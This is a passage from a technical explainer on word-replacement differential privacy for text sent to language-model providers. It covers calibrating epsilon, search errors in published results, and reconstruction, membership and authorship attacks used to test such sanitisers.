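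Because the noise could move the vector closer to any of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens, the original needs a much higher ε to remain the nearest token than it would with only one neighbour. The largest of 30,000 random draws from a bell curve is usually about four standard deviations above the average. At ε = 175, the midpoint to a neighbour 1.5 units away is 0.75/0.16, or about 4.7, standard deviations away, so the noise usually doesn't carry the vector past the midpoint to any neighbour. At ε = 100, the midpoint is 2.7 standard deviations away, and the vector often ends up closer to another token.

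The last column of the table is calculated on this basis, assuming that all tokens lie exactly 1.5 units from one another, a distance chosen to fit the results at small ε. This crude model works well up to ε = 100. Above that, it overestimates how many tokens survive, probably because some real tokens have much closer neighbours, such as their own plurals, which can still replace them when the noise is small.

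Training places related words near each other, so a word's nearest neighbours in the embedding are usually related to it. Asghar and colleagues therefore rejected a more familiar explanation, that the nearest and farthest points are almost the same distance away, as happens in many kinds of high-dimensional data, which makes the idea of a nearest neighbour meaningless. In word embeddings, the distance to the nearest neighbours is instead large compared with the differences in distance from one neighbour to the next.

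The same geometry gives a rough way to predict where a new set of embeddings will go from changing most words to changing few. In both the GloVe and Word2Vec tests, the switch came when half the distance to the nearest neighbour was about 2.5 times the spread of the noise. If d is the average distance from a word to its nearest neighbour, this happens at

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{5\sqrt n}{d}$$

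The distances in the next table are twice the half-distances that Asghar and colleagues measured on 5,000 random words from each set. The last column gives the result of the formula.

| Embeddings | Dimensions | Average distance to nearest neighbour | Estimated ε at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (Wikipedia) | 50 | 2.7 | 13 |
| GloVe (Wikipedia) | 100 | 2.8 | 18 |
| GloVe (Wikipedia) | 300 | 5.8 | 15 |
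| fastText | 300 | 3.0 | 29 |
| Word2Vec | 300 | 1.5 | 57 |

For GloVe, the estimate barely depends on the number of dimensions, because the distances between words grow along with the spread of the noise. Asghar and colleagues also conclude that extra dimensions make the problem only slightly worse.

### Exact and approximate search

Almost every word in 300-dimensional GloVe should therefore come back unchanged once ε is well above 15. Feyisetan and colleagues did not report this, and their examples at much higher values of ε show many words replaced by related ones. Carpentier and colleagues found the likely reason when they tried to reproduce the results.

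To measure N_w for the 319,774 words that GloVe and fastText share, a program has to repeat MADLIB's slow search about 320 million times for each value of ε. Programmers often speed this up with an approximate search, which checks only part of the vocabulary and sometimes misses the nearest word. Feyisetan and colleagues' paper describes an exact search, but Carpentier and colleagues noticed that related code from the same company, Amazon, uses an approximate one. They tried both on three of the original examples, and counted how often each word came back in 1,000 runs:

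| Word | Approximate, ε = 19 | Exact, ε = 19 | Approximate, ε = 43 | Exact, ε = 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| encryption | 315 | 995 | 910 | 1,000 |
| hockey | 593 | 996 | 989 | 1,000 |
| spacecraft | 385 | 985 | 876 | 1,000 |

The approximate search produced results like the published ones, such as replacing "encryption" with "encrypted" or "cryptographic". Across the whole shared vocabulary, it returned the original word about 11% of the time at ε = 25 and 40% at ε = 50. The exact search returned the original word more than 99% of the time at every ε from 25 up.

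At ε = 19, the noise is about 16 units long, and the original word's nearest neighbour is usually only about 6% further from the noisy point than the word itself. An approximate search can easily return the neighbour instead of the original word. Most of the sensible replacements in the original examples therefore seem to have come from search errors.

Carpentier and colleagues are right that this changes the protection dramatically, but it doesn't break the formal guarantee. An approximate search is still post-processing, as long as it uses only the noisy point and a public vocabulary. Both programs satisfy the same inequality with the same ε, even though the one with exact search sends the original word three times as often. The approximate version's extra protection depends on the settings of a software library, so an update that made the search more accurate would make it less private.

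It also casts doubt on published charts of N_w and S_w, possibly including Feyisetan and colleagues' worst-case figures for 50 dimensions. Anyone who picked ε from those charts and then used an exact search could be sending nearly unaltered text.

### Repairs

Asghar and colleagues propose adding a step after the search. MADLIB finds the word nearest to the noisy point as usual, but doesn't output it straight away. The program ranks the vocabulary by distance from that word, giving the word itself rank 0, its nearest neighbour rank 1 and so on. It then outputs a word v with probability

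$$\Pr[v]\propto e^{-c\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{rank}(v)}$$

Ranks work better than distances because the first neighbour is always one step away, however isolated the word is. The constant c controls how far down the ranking the program tends to go, and must be found by trial and error for each vocabulary. Asghar and colleagues chose 0.04 for 300-dimensional GloVe and 0.007 for Word2Vec. Close neighbours now appear regularly, as intended. With GloVe at ε = 20, the output is the word that the search found 55% of the time, its nearest neighbour 25% of the time and the next nearest 11% of the time.

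The ranking has to start from the word the search found. Starting from the user's own word would be simpler, but it would use the private text a second time and break the metric guarantee. Ranks aren't a proper distance, because word A can be word B's second-nearest neighbour while B is only A's fourth. Asghar and colleagues leave open whether a true distance could even out the gaps in the same way.

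The repair does more for the usefulness of the text than for its privacy. At ε = 20, the exact search nearly always finds the user's original word, so the new step mostly chooses among that word and its closest neighbours. Six words account for about 98% of the outputs. N_w drops from 99% to about 55%, but a provider that receives "encrypted" can still be fairly sure that the original was one of a handful of related words, which may reveal too much when the word is a patient's diagnosis.

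The code also needs to include the constant c. Carpentier and colleagues used the repair in their experiments, but their printed algorithm omits c. Without it, at ε = 35, the program would choose a neighbour only about once in 10¹⁵ draws, so the step would have practically no effect.

Other mechanisms are unlikely to solve the problem. Asghar and colleagues tested SanText's formula and found that it almost never picked close neighbours either. They expect the same of the Mahalanobis mechanism, because it still searches for the nearest word, and of TEM, because it still relies on distances. They also considered a method from location privacy that adapts the protection to how many people are in each area. That would mean dividing the embedding space into cells, and cutting each of 300 dimensions just once gives about 10⁹⁰ cells.

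Qu and colleagues suggest compressing the embeddings into fewer dimensions with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances but would distort some of them. Cutting 768 dimensions to 192 would halve the spread of the noise at a given ε, so the user could halve ε and keep about the same N_w. This would strengthen the privacy guarantee. They left the experiment for later.

### Choosing a value

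Recent work on rewriting whole texts chooses ε by examining the output. *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) measures how similar in meaning each mechanism's output is to the original and looks for values of ε that give a similarity between 40% and 80%. The resulting values were 25 to 100 for one mechanism, 50 to 75 for a second and 750 to 2,500 for a third. This method helps keep the text usable, but similarity doesn't measure privacy, since a sentence can lose most of its meaning and still contain a patient's name.

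*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) calibrates by privacy instead, comparing mechanisms by how well attackers do against them. It finds that the same stated ε gives very different protection from one mechanism to the next, partly because some papers state ε per token and others per sentence. A user of word replacement can combine the two approaches:

1. **Fix everything except ε.** Choose the mechanism, the embeddings and the vocabulary, and decide whether to scale the vectors. Use an exact search, or compare the approximate one with an exact one on a few hundred noisy points.
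2. **Find a starting value.** For MADLIB, measure the average distance d from a word to its nearest neighbour and calculate 5√n/d. Test about ten values between half and one and a half times that number, because the switch from unrelated to unchanged words is steep.
3. **Measure the words that matter.** List a few hundred names, illnesses, drugs and places, and run each one 1,000 times at every test value. Record N_w and S_w for each word, and look at the worst ones as well as the average.
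4. **Set the privacy limit before looking at accuracy.** Decide how many sensitive words a typical message contains and what chance of exposing one is acceptable, then work out the highest N_w allowed. Keep the largest ε at which every listed word meets it.
5. **Try the task on public or invented text.** The same ε can ruin one message and barely touch another. In Carpentier and colleagues' tests with Llama's embeddings at ε = 500, a fifth of the summaries scored below 0.25 for similarity to the original article and another fifth scored above 0.62. Real messages are unsuitable for this step, because a setting chosen by looking at private text can itself reveal something about that text, and sending several versions of one message lets the provider average out the noise.
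6. **Attack the result.** Try to recover the original words from the sanitised examples using their context, and lower ε if too many come back. If the text is then useless for the task, change the embeddings or the mechanism and start again from step 1, since no value of ε will work for that combination.

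## Testing a sanitiser by trying to recover the original words

That procedure ends with an attack on the sanitised text because the replacement rate, the share of words the sanitiser changes, is the easiest figure to report but a poor measure of privacy. Like N_w, it counts a changed word as hidden even if the provider could easily work out the original. It also counts every unchanged word as exposed. But if many other words could have turned into "asthma", a provider that receives "asthma" can't be sure the user wrote it.

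A better test is to sanitise some texts, run a program that guesses the original words, as the provider could, and count the correct guesses. Researchers call this a reconstruction attack, and the share of sanitised words it recovers is the attack success rate. A low rate is reassuring only if the attack was strong.

### Three simple attacks

Qu and colleagues used the nearest-embedding attack on film reviews. It guesses the word whose embedding is closest to whatever the provider received. If the user sends words, the attack just guesses that every word is unchanged, so it is not a real test of a sanitiser on its own.

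Yue and colleagues tested SanText with masked-word prediction. The attacker hides each word of the sanitised text in turn and uses BERT to fill the gap from the words around it. This attack uses the context but ignores the substitute word, which is often the best clue to the original. It works well only if most of the neighbouring words are intact.

To build an inversion model, the attacker runs their own text through the same sanitiser and trains the model on the resulting pairs of original and sanitised words. The sanitiser's rules are public, so the attacker needs no secret information. The model can learn, for example, that a rare substitute usually stands for a particular common word. The usual version translates each word back separately, so it ignores context.

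*On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests all three attacks on SanText+ and CusText+, the versions that change only words they treat as sensitive. None of the three was always the best. On news articles at ε = 1, more than nine in ten of the sensitive words had changed, but the trained model still recovered roughly a quarter of all the sensitive words, while the nearest-embedding attack recovered fewer than 9%. On question-and-answer pairs at ε = 3.2, masked-word prediction and the trained model recovered less than half as many words as the other attacks did. Most words stay unchanged at that setting, so simply assuming that nothing changed is hard to beat.

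### The best possible guess

None of these attacks combines everything the provider knows. Suppose the provider receives the word y. For each word x that the user might have written, the provider can calculate how likely the sanitiser was to turn x into y, and can estimate how common x is in texts of this kind. By Bayes' rule, the best guess is the word with the largest product of the two:

$$\hat x=\arg\max_{x}\;\Pr[M(x)=y]\,\Pr(x)$$

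Suppose the output is "clinic". The sanitiser leaves "clinic" unchanged with probability 0.64 and turns "hospital" into "clinic" with probability 0.2, but people write "hospital" six times as often as "clinic", so the original word was more likely "hospital".

| Possible original | Probability of becoming "clinic" | Relative frequency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| clinic | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| hospital | 0.20 | 6 | 1.20 |

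The best guess is therefore "hospital". If "hospital" and "clinic" are the only possible words, this guess is right 1.20/1.84, or about 65%, of the time, while the nearest-embedding attack would guess "clinic" and be right 35% of the time. No strategy does better on average than guessing the most probable word, because the chance that a guess is right is the probability that the guessed word was the original.

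The example also shows that a high average success rate can mislead, because it can come entirely from common words while rarer ones stay hidden. If "clinic" and "hospital" were the only two words in the vocabulary, the best guess would be "hospital" whichever word came out. That guess would be right six times in seven, or 86% of the time, but an attacker could do equally well by always guessing "hospital" without looking at the sanitised text, and would never recover "clinic".

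A fair test therefore compares the attack with a trivial guess. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) includes this comparison in software for testing a different arrangement, in which the user's device runs the first layers of a language model and sends on the intermediate numbers. The guess is always the most common token in the attacker's own reference text. It was right 2.6% of the time on Wikipedia articles and 20.3% of the time on computer code, so recovering 25% of the tokens would be a serious leak for the articles but hardly a leak for the code.

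### Adding the context

The words around "clinic" are evidence too, even though the sanitiser has changed many of them. If c stands for the rest of the sanitised sentence, the best guess becomes

$$\hat x=\arg\max_{x}\;\Pr[M(x)=y]\,\Pr(x)\,\Pr(c\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the surrounding words are three times as likely to appear around "clinic" as around "hospital". The product for "clinic" rises to 1.92, which is higher than 1.20, so the best guess switches back to "clinic" and is right about 62% of the time.

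The new factor is hard to calculate because c is a sequence of random substitutes, so Tong and colleagues estimate it with BERT. Their attack first ranks the candidates without context and keeps the top ten. It then puts each candidate into the sanitised sentence and uses a BERT classifier to predict whether the candidate and the received word fit together there. To train the classifier, they sanitise each of the attacker's own sentences 100 times and mark which candidates match the original words.

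### How much Tong and colleagues recovered

Tong and colleagues sanitised 20,000 sentences from each of four public datasets: SST-2 film reviews, AG News articles, Yelp reviews and QNLI, which pairs questions with passages that may answer them. The attacker knew the mechanism and had a shadow dataset of another 1,000 unsanitised sentences from the same public dataset. The success rates cover only the words that the mechanism treats as sensitive.

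According to CusText's formula, at ε = 4 the sanitiser changes a word in a group of 20 at least 72% of the time. With CusText+ on the film reviews at this setting, the contextual attack still recovered 50.3% of the sensitive words. The trained inversion model recovered about 34%, a figure calculated from the improvement that Tong and colleagues report.

Tong and colleagues estimate that a perfectly informed attacker would have recovered 52.5%. To calculate this limit, they gave the attack the true word frequencies of the private text instead of frequencies counted in the 1,000 shadow sentences. Such a limit is exact for attacks that ignore context, but this one is an estimate because it relies on BERT to judge which words fit together, and a stronger language model might do better. They leave the exact limit for attacks that use context as an open problem.

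The attack recovered 47.0% when it kept only the top candidate from the first ranking, so context added only about three percentage points here. The 20 words in a CusText group are meant to be similar, so they probably fit the same sentences about equally well. Context helped more against SanText+, which can replace a sensitive word with almost any other. At ε = 2 on the film reviews, context raised the estimated limit by a relative 30%.

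Lowering ε can't remove all of the leak from CusText+, because the provider always knows the original word's group and can guess its most common member. If one word in the group is far more common than the rest, that guess is usually right. The published success rates don't separate the success of such guesses from what an attacker learns from the noise.

For SanText+, the success rate depends much more on ε. The table gives the share of sensitive words that the attack recovered without using context.

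| Dataset | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.8 | ε = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 18.0% | 65.0% | 84.3% |
| QNLI (questions and passages) | 15.5% | 71.1% | 86.5% |
| AG News (news articles) | 22.3% | 71.2% | 89.4% |

Over roughly this range, a classifier in Yue and colleagues' tests on SST-2 gained only about six points of accuracy, while the attacker went from recovering fewer than a fifth of the sensitive words to recovering most of them. The gain in accuracy seems small for the amount of privacy lost.

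The attacks also need little time or data. The one without context took less than five minutes to process 1,000 words, and the contextual one took less than 25 minutes. With a shadow dataset of only 200 sentences, the contextual attack on CusText+ still recovered 47.3% of words, and with 1,600 sentences it recovered 50.8%. But the shadow text has to resemble the private text. When Tong and colleagues used film reviews to attack the QNLI questions and passages, their methods did only about as well as the simpler attacks. A provider that already serves other medical practices would not have this problem with our practice's messages.

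### Personal names

Names are harder for a frequency-based attack because a particular surname may never appear in the shadow dataset. Its estimated frequency would then be zero, and the attack would never guess it. Tong and colleagues therefore add a small constant, one divided by the number of tokens in the shadow dataset, to every word's frequency. The attack can then guess a word missing from that dataset if the sanitiser's probabilities make it likely enough. With SanText+ at ε = 3.2 on the film reviews, the constant raised the share of words recovered from 68% to 84%, so many of the recovered words were missing from the shadow dataset.

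They also tried to recover personal names from Yelp reviews. At ε = 1, the limit without context was 41.5% higher than the nearest-embedding attack's success rate, and the estimated limit with context was 96.1% higher than the trained model's. These relative gains can look large when the absolute rates are low. CusText+ leaves at most about 8% of the words in a full group unchanged at ε = 1, so guessing that every word is unchanged would succeed at most about 8% of the time, and a 41.5% improvement on that would mean recovering about one name in nine. Both limits also assume a perfectly informed attacker, and a real one would recover somewhat fewer names.

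### Asking a language model to undo the noise

An attacker can use an existing chat model instead of building any of this. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, asked chat models to restore text sanitised with MADLIB. In the prompt, they included an example of a sanitised text with its original, and told the model that it might have seen the original of the new text before. They call this the black-box attack because it needs no access to the model's weights.

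Pang and colleagues ran the test on 284 short passages from Wikipedia. They used software to find names, places, dates, numbers and similar details in each original, then counted how many of the details missing from the sanitised version were recovered.

They also fine-tuned smaller open models (up to 6.9 billion parameters) to turn sanitised text back into the original. For each of three sources (general web pages, Wikipedia and emails from the energy company Enron), they used 8,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of texts in which the model recovered at least one missing detail, and the second is the average share of missing details it recovered.

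| Model and test text | ε = 12 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, black-box, Wikipedia | 94.0% / 56.4% | 77.1% / 26.8% | 9.2% / 1.0% |
| GPT-4o, black-box, Wikipedia | 91.2% / 46.6% | 65.5% / 16.7% | 6.3% / 0.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, black-box, Wikipedia | 82.4% / 31.6% | 59.5% / 12.5% | 6.0% / 0.6% |
| OPT 6.7B, fine-tuned, Wikipedia | 63.8% / 19.5% | 51.8% / 10.0% | 8.9% / 0.9% |
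| OPT 6.7B, fine-tuned, Enron emails | 58.3% / 17.0% | 38.6% / 7.2% | 5.2% / 0.6% |
| OPT 6.7B, fine-tuned, web pages | 36.1% / 14.2% | 21.9% / 5.9% | 2.4% / 0.6% |

Pang and colleagues' summary gives the first kind of figure, such as 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a text counts as a success if even one date is recovered correctly. The second figure better shows how much leaks. Many of the restored details were also wrong. At ε = 8, fewer than a third of the details that Claude 3.5 Sonnet added matched the original, and an attacker would not know which ones were right.

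Pang and colleagues used 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, with which MADLIB leaves most words unchanged at ε = 12, so the models had a lot of intact text to work with. At ε = 4, the text was close to random words and the models recovered almost nothing, but such text would also be useless to the medical practice.

The black-box results probably depend partly on memory. One passage described the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest in Copenhagen, Denmark. MADLIB at ε = 8 replaced the city and country but left "eurovision", "song" and "2014". GPT-4 restored Copenhagen, the previous year's winning song and its singer. Claude 3 Opus also named the contest's three presenters, whom the original passage didn't mention, so it was recalling the event as well as undoing the noise. Pang and colleagues assumed that the chat models had seen the passages in training, but couldn't measure how much this helped. A model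 couldn't use memory in this way to recover a patient's private message.

The results from fine-tuned models are better evidence about unfamiliar text. When Pang and colleagues tested OPT 6.7B on Wikipedia passages it had not seen, it recovered 17.5% of the missing details at ε = 12, almost as many as on passages from its training data. So this attack can work on text the model hasn't memorised. The email results are the closest guide to private messages. They suggest that a small fine-tuned model recovers perhaps one missing detail in six at ε = 12 and one in fourteen at ε = 8. A larger model with the same training would probably recover more.

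### Why these attacks don't break the guarantee

None of these attacks breaks the mathematical guarantee, which limits only how far the sanitised text can shift the attacker's beliefs. For two possible originals x and x′, the odds after seeing the output y satisfy

$$\frac{\Pr(x\mid y)}{\Pr(x'\mid y)}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon d(x,x')}\,\frac{\Pr(x)}{\Pr(x')}$$

In the earlier example, the attacker starts with odds of six to one in favour of "hospital". Seeing "clinic" divides those odds by 0.64/0.2, or 3.2, leaving about 1.9 to one. The attacker's guess is often right because of what they knew beforehand, and the output has made them less sure of that guess.

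The attacks show how weak the guarantee is at values of ε that leave text usable. With CusText at ε = 4, any output can be up to 55 times as likely under one word of a group as under another. If the provider gives a word a 5% chance before seeing the output, the guarantee allows that to rise to 74% afterwards. With MADLIB at ε = 12 and 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the limit on this ratio for a word and its nearest neighbour is typically more than 100 trillion, which would allow practical certainty. At ε = 4 the limit is still about 49,000, so the language models' low recovery rate there, about 1% of details, was due to the typical size of the noise rather than to the guarantee.

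### Rewriting the text before sending it

The user can run the same kind of reconstruction before the provider does. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest sanitising a text, asking a language model to rewrite the result as fluent prose, and sending only the rewrite. The rewriting is post-processing, so the formal guarantee still holds. It also changes the number of words, whereas word-by-word replacement reveals the original count.

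The researchers showed each model three sanitised texts with their originals, then asked it to recover the original of a new one. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. To measure privacy, the researchers trained classifiers to identify who had written each text. One attacker trained its classifier on ordinary text, and a better-informed one used text processed in the same way as the target.

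The table shows results for MADLIB before and after rewriting by GPT-4o mini. The maximum similarity is 1, for texts with the same meaning, and lower figures for the attackers mean better privacy.

| Measure | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original, Yelp reviews | 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.45 → 0.53 | 0.71 → 0.76 |
| Authors identified by the informed attacker, Yelp | 73.5% → 25.6% | 76.0% → 50.6% | 84.0% → 76.5% |
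| Authors identified by the informed attacker, Enron | 20.9% → 12.7% | 28.4% → 25.5% | 33.3% → 31.2% |
| Authors identified by the attacker trained on ordinary text, Enron | 7.0% → 9.9% | 11.9% → 23.1% | 14.7% → 29.5% |
| Mental-health posts sorted correctly | 63.4% → 53.5% | 63.4% → 51.6% | 68.5% → 56.8% |

On Yelp at ε = 1, rewriting brought the informed attacker's accuracy close to 17%, which is what always guessing the most frequent reviewer would achieve. The benefit shrank quickly as ε rose, and it depended on which model did the rewriting. With Gemini, the informed attacker's accuracy was 34.7% at ε = 1 and 81.7% at ε = 20.

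In the Enron results, rewriting the garbled text with GPT-4o mini helped one attacker and hindered the other. The attacker trained on ordinary emails did better after rewriting, probably because the text looked like an email again. But a provider that receives the garbled text could do the same rewriting itself, so the user reveals nothing extra by doing it first. The informed attacker is the one to plan for, and at ε = 20 rewriting hardly affected that attacker.

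It is less clear whether the rewritten text is still useful. On Yelp, a classifier that sorted reviews into positive and negative scored 93.2% before rewriting and 92.7% after it at ε = 1, but both scores are about what it would get by calling every review positive. In the mental-health task, a classifier sorted about 70 test posts into four categories, such as depression and anxiety. Its score fell from 63.4% to 53.5% at ε = 1, but rewriting may not have caused the fall. Each score was the same in three separate training runs, which suggests that the classifier was putting every post in the most common category. Two categories can't hold 63.4% and 53.5% of the same posts, because that adds up to more than 100%, so the two scores probably come from different test posts.

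In one Enron email, the writer was arranging a birthday weekend in Bolinas, California. MADLIB at ε = 1 turned the email into nonsense beginning "tabloid collingwood mules", and GPT-4o mini rewrote this as a cheerful account of Collingwood fans and a prosciutto party. A provider would learn little about the original email from the rewrite, but a summary of it would be useless, and a fluent false message is harder to spot than a garbled one. At ε = 20, the rewritten email still contained Bolinas and the names Karen, David and Nina, because MADLIB had left them unchanged.

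Because Meisenbacher and colleagues fixed a total ε per text, the values in the table apply to a text of average length. At the highest setting, a text half as long gets ε = 40 per word and so has much less protection.

A practice trying this would have to run the rewriting model on its own computers, because otherwise the model's provider would still receive the sanitised text. The examples in the prompt should be invented, since a model that has seen real messages could copy details from them, and the post-processing argument would no longer apply. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, which anyone can download, gave results broadly similar to GPT-4o mini's on the Enron emails. But a practice with a computer powerful enough to run them could perhaps summarise the original messages itself and send nothing to a provider.

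### Running the test

The models in these experiments date from early 2025 or earlier, and providers now have much more capable ones. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (March 2026) includes MADLIB in its tests but still uses GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) uses newer models, but to remove references to a film series from online comments rather than to undo random word replacement. The published success rates for language models are therefore best read as a minimum for what a provider could achieve today. This doesn't apply to Tong and colleagues' exact limit for recovery without context, which no model can beat unless it uses the surrounding words.

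A tester should use the strongest model available, on public or invented text that resembles the real messages. Asking the same model to try again may add little. In the character-level study, GPT-4o mini recovered 17.9% of the sensitive words in medical records at ε = 5.5 on its first attempt and 19.3% after a second. It recovered about 70% of the other words, so an average over all words would have greatly overstated the leak of sensitive ones.

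Averages can also hide a leak. In Politis and Pappas's tests on passages of 32 tokens, giving the attacker extra information raised the share of tokens recovered only slightly, from 94.2% to 97.4%, but raised the share of passages recovered without error from 13.7% to 37.8%. Against one of the defences they tried, the attacker recovered at most 1.5% of passages in full but still got 48% to 66% of the names. The practice should count recovered names separately, because they matter more to it than complete passages.

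Politis and Pappas also require testers to run every attack on unprotected data first, since an attack that fails there can't show that a defence works. For word replacement, the equivalent is to try the attack at a very high ε, where it should recover nearly every original word.

How much can be recovered depends as much on the kind of text as on the attack. Using the same method, Politis and Pappas recovered 63% of the tokens in Wikipedia articles, 65% in computer code and 100% in artificial clinical notes written from templates. Real notes vary more, but referral letters and repeat-prescription requests often follow a fixed form too. A medical practice that tested its sanitiser only on film reviews could badly underestimate how much of these documents a model provider can recover.

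## What sanitised training data still reveals

If a provider trains a model only on sanitised messages, the model can reveal no more about the originals than the sanitised messages do. This follows from the post-processing property, because training is a calculation on text that has already left the user's device. The provider gains nothing by attacking its own model, since it already has the sanitised text. A thief or another customer who can only query the model will usually learn less than the provider.

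However, the original text must be kept out of the training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) considers an organisation that trains a model on real records and later has to release a redacted copy of them, for example under a court order. The model is a diffusion language model, which can fill a gap using the text on both sides. After fine-tuning on Enron emails, it restored 40.5% of the masked email addresses exactly, compared with 1.4% before fine-tuning. In *R.R.*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) prompt a language model to repeat a masked text with the gaps filled in, then rank the candidates it produces. Both attacks rely on the model's memory of the originals, which a model trained only on sanitised text does not have.

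A model trained on the sanitised text is safe if the text is safe, but the text's privacy guarantee is weaker for a whole training set than for a single word.

### Message lengths and losses that add up

Feyisetan and colleagues designed MADLIB for users who each submit one word, and they do not claim theoretical protection for everything a user writes. The medical practice's patients each write hundreds of words, often over several messages.

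The proof does extend to longer texts, but only if the two texts it compares have the same number of words. Suppose x has 12 words and x′ has 13, and let Z be the set of all 12-word texts. A mechanism that replaces words one for one always turns x into a member of Z and never does so with x′. As Mattern and colleagues point out, the guarantee would then require

$$1=\Pr[M(x)\in Z]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in Z]=0,$$

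which is false for every ε.

If the sanitiser leaves full stops in place, the provider can count the words in each sentence. A message of five sentences, each with 20 plausible lengths, has 3.2 million possible length patterns, so its pattern could easily be unique among a few thousand messages. Anyone with a copy of the original message could then check whether it was in the training set by counting words. Removing punctuation and cutting or padding every message to the same length before sanitising it could prevent this.

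The loss also grows with every word, since the limit for a text of n words under the strict local form is e^(nε). For 50 words with ε = 1, the limit is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and for ten such messages from the same patient it is e⁵⁰⁰. Meisenbacher and colleagues add up the losses this way for Yelp reviews, which average 209 words in their data. An ε of 20 per word becomes a total of 4,172 per review.

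Metric differential privacy makes this growth harder to see, because it appears in the distance between the texts and not in ε. Mattern and colleagues compare "Today I feel great" with "I feel great today", which differ in style only in where the writer puts the time. Adding "and will get a coffee" after "great" in both sentences leaves that difference unchanged. But the metric compares the texts position by position, and moving "today" shifts all the other words. If the words at each position lie six units apart, the distance is 24 between the short sentences and 54 between the long ones. With ε fixed at 1, the limit rises from about 26 billion to about 3 × 10²³.

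### A name that occurs many times

The growing privacy loss does the most practical damage when words are repeated. Suppose a patient signs every message with the same surname, and the practice uploads them all together. MADLIB draws fresh noise for each signature, so the provider receives many independent clues to the same name.

When Qu and colleagues tested the word "emotions" at ε = 100, it stayed unchanged 14% of the time, and the substitutes were so varied that two of them would match only about once in 10,000 pairs. If the surname behaves the same way, the provider can try to identify it by looking for a word that comes up more than once.

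| Copies of the name | Chance that the real name appears at least twice | Chance that any substitute appears at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 42% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 79% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 9% |

With 20 copies, a repeated word is almost certainly the real name. With 50, a substitute may also appear twice, but the real name should appear about seven times. A smaller ε only means the provider needs more copies to identify the name.

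If the user sends noisy vectors instead of words, the provider can average the noisy copies of the same word's vector. The spread of the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so the average of nine vectors at ε = 50 is about as accurate as one vector at ε = 150. In their tests, Qu and colleagues recovered 1.5% of tokens at ε = 50 and 85% at ε = 150.

The practice could instead draw one substitute for each name and use it every time. The provider then gets only one clue to the name but can link the patient's messages, as it can with Prϵϵmpt's encrypted names. This also gives up part of the guarantee, because if two substitutes differ, the provider knows that the original names differed too.

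### Labels

A provider that trains a classifier also needs the correct label for each example, and word replacement doesn't hide it. Meisenbacher and colleagues used mental-health posts, each labelled as depression, anxiety, PTSD and trauma, or suicidal thoughts and self-harm. A provider training on those posts could read the writer's problem from the label, even if every word of the post were random. Renaming the categories A to D would help only until the provider worked out what they meant, perhaps from the words that weren't replaced.

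The user could randomise the labels with the coin-flip method from surveys. With four labels, the program keeps the true one with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+3}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. At ε = 1, fewer than half of the labels (48%) would be correct, and at ε = 3 the figure would be 87%. The practice would have to add this ε to the loss from the words.

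### Testing whether someone's text was in the training set

The mere presence of a person's text in the training set can be sensitive. If the practice trains a model only on messages from patients with depression, anyone who can show that a message was among them learns the sender's diagnosis. Researchers call an attempt to show this a membership test.

Feyisetan and colleagues ran a test on search queries using an existing auditing program that tries to identify which queries a system was trained on. They trained the program on 100 users, with another 100 as negative examples, then added a new user whose queries they had scrambled. The program identified the original queries perfectly, and it did equally well against two older scrambling methods. The table shows its results against MADLIB with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors.

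| ε | AUC | Share of training queries found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 0% |
| 17 | 0.11 | 0% |
| 23 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 29 | 0.61 | 2% |
| 35 | 0.85 | 9% |
| 47 | 0.93 | 30% |
| 52 | 0.98 | 50% |

The AUC is the probability that the auditor ranks a random query from the training set above a random query from outside it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

An AUC far below 0.5 doesn't show that the two groups were hard to tell apart, although Feyisetan and colleagues describe the results up to ε = 23 as better than chance for privacy. An attacker who reversed the auditor's ranking at ε = 6 would get an AUC of 0.94. The auditor may have ranked scrambled queries low because they looked unlike normal ones, in which case the reversed ranking would detect scrambling rather than membership.

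The results around ε = 23 probably also depend on the approximate search that Carpentier and colleagues uncovered. An exact search would have left the queries at ε = 23 almost identical to the originals, and the auditor recognised the originals every time.

Membership tests have improved since then. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look at the words that a fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. If the text was in the training data, fine-tuning tends to have raised the probability of the correct words at those positions. The test runs the text once through the original model and once through the fine-tuned one, and needs no training of its own. Ilić and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models carry substantially greater privacy risks than researchers had thought.

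An outsider who has a patient's original message can't apply this test directly to a model trained on sanitised text, because the training data contains a random variant of the message instead. The words that sanitisation left unchanged still provide evidence, so the test should work better as ε rises. The provider doesn't need the test, because it can compare the original with the sanitised messages on its servers.

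### Recognising the author

Writing style can identify the writer of a message even when the message contains no names. Mattern and colleagues tested this with 10,000 film reviews by ten IMDb users and 15,729 business reviews by ten Yelp users. They sanitised the reviews using MADLIB and 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, then trained one BERT classifier to identify the author and another to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

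They scored both classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With two classes, it combines the numbers of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

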